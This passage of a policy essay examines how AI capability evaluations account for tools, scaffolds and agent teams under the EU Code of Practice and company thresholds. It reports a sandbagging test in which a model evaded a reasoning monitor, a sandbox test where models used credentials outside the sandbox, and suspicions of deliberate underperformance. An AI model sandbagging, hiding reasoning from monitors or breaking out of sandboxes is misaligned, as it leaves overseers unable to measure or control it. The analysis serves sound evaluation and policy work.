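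The Code's rule on updates comes closest to this proposal. Before release, a developer gives the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if a change seriously weakens the explanation. The Code's examples of such changes include access to additional tools and an increase in the compute a model uses while it works.

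A developer that deliberately changes a model has to finish a full reassessment before putting the new version on the market. This seems to include adding a tool, because under the Code, versions with different tools are versions of the same model. If someone else releases a much better scaffold, the developer only has to update its report within a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out.

Apollo's proposal is stricter because it covers every planned change, while the Code lets the developer judge whether a change is serious enough. Under the Code, many small changes could therefore pass without a new test, even if they add up to a large change. The Code partly addresses this by requiring an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions.

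OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of the idea for their own staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Astra's network and tool access during development and paused work that didn't meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model then had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and only some staff could use it at first. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review the company carries out before deploying a model internally.

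What developers do after a public release is harder to judge. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Apollo would want an audit before such a launch. The card's change log lists the new appendix but doesn't show whether OpenAI repeated any capability tests.

### Company thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

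- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Both conditions describe an outcome, so a model can meet them using any tool. An agent that succeeded only by hiring an expert would not meet the first condition, which excludes human intervention. Neither condition excludes help from other AI agents. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access", so the decision concerns the model together with its affordances.

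Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an even broader threshold for AI research. One question is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's AI development, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. This would count everything the company achieves with subagents, scaffolds, programs that the models write and help from staff. An evaluator doesn't need to list in advance the ways AI could speed up the work, but has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

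That estimate can be contentious. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for deciding that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as three. METR's figure was for a newer internal model, so it doesn't settle whether Mythos 5.2 met the threshold. The day after the release, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

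A threshold like this can show that a company's AI has become very useful, but not which tool or agent made it so. It also can't replace tests for biology or cybersecurity, where risks should be identified before they cause harm.

### What the GPT-6 Astra tests supplied

OpenAI tried different scaffolds and prompts "where relevant" and treats its results as lower bounds. The tools varied considerably from test to test. Where OpenAI reports biology results for both the released model and a version trained not to refuse, the table shows the better score.

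| Test | Help that OpenAI describes | Score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on practical laboratory knowledge | None | 90.0%, counting refusals as correct | 80% |
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations | Measurements for about half of the mutations | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting how well virus shells assemble | Python and web search | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria evolves | Python, sequence-analysis tools and three families of specialist models | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |
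| ExploitBench (exploiting known software flaws) | Source code, the fix, debugging tools and five attempts | 100% | None given |

The virus evolution test came closest to delegation, because the model could use specialist biology models. The model still missed the threshold by a wide margin. OpenAI's descriptions of these five tests don't mention subagents or give a token limit, so readers can't tell whether a team of agents or a longer run would have done better.

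The model scored 63.3% on the laboratory questions, well below the threshold. OpenAI then counted 16 of the 60 answers as correct because they were refusals or incomplete, which raised the score to 90%. This correction gives a cautious estimate when a model refuses, but it can't make up for a tool that the evaluator didn't supply.

On ExploitBench, the model once failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because the model had learned about old flaws in training, though recalling another flaw would also work in a real attack. OpenAI also built a version with 20 newer flaws, and the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI notes that its published results on this newer test come from a special access level called Daybreak Blue, not the default product.

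The Code also asks evaluators to reduce the risk of sandbagging. OpenAI tested sandbagging by telling Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to do this. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it held back in the real capability tests.

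### Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic has tested whether its models use affordances the evaluator didn't offer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

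Since Mythos 5.2 is the more capable hacker, its lower figure probably reflects restraint more than inability. The test is therefore better evidence of what the model tends to do than of what it can do. The model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it may be less restrained in ordinary use.

In another test, expert teams had 16 hours to complete research tasks with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported serious problems with the tools and products the teams used, which may not have been the model's fault. With better tools, the same model might have helped more.

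The tests may also fall behind how people use these models. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2, coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. If customers can run teams like this, the Code's rule on expected use would seem to call for capability tests with large teams too. Help Net Security gives no team size or token budget for Anthropic's sandbox test or its main bug-finding benchmark.

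Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. The results may also differ because the evaluators used different tasks, tools or budgets, and a reader would need to know these to choose between the explanations.

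OpenAI also decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In one of the tests, the model must improve another language model within "a fixed budget of time and compute". The description Mowshowitz quotes does not give the size of that budget.

Missing details in a public system card don't prove that a developer broke the Code. Signatories send the AI Office a fuller report, which must explain how they drew out the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. They have to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

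### The argument over flexible wording

Developers have good reasons to want flexible rules. Signatories to the Code accept that the best ways to test models are still changing, and the Code lets them use new methods that work at least as well as established ones. A rule written in 2024 might have set a token budget that was too small for 2026 models. A compulsory scaffold would also suit some models better than others, as METR found with ReAct and Triframe. Sharkey and colleagues want much more auditing, but in 2023 they thought standards in many areas were too immature for auditors to simply check compliance.

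Critics object that a developer can satisfy a flexible rule with weak elicitation. Testing with either one scaffold or twenty would fit OpenAI's phrase "where relevant". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's decisions on its thresholds are based on "vibes", because the company doesn't specify what result would have led it to decide differently. He agrees with its decision on biology but objects to the method. If nobody knows in advance which score would count as dangerous, a developer has less reason to search hard for a better setup.

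Outside evaluators can help only if they have enough time and access. The UK's AISI had limited time to test GPT-6 Astra, according to the Astra card, and couldn't finish its agent-based tests of how easily people could monitor the model. Mowshowitz thinks METR ran few tests of its own on Mythos 5.2. Under the Code, developers should give outside evaluators the same kind of time and resources as internal ones, but they may release a model without outside evaluation if they search early and find nobody qualified.

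Regulators could require developers to publish the tools, scaffolds, team sizes, token limits and numbers of attempts they used, while leaving evaluators free to choose their own methods. Some details of a dangerous task have to stay secret because they could help an attacker, but publishing a token limit rarely carries that risk.
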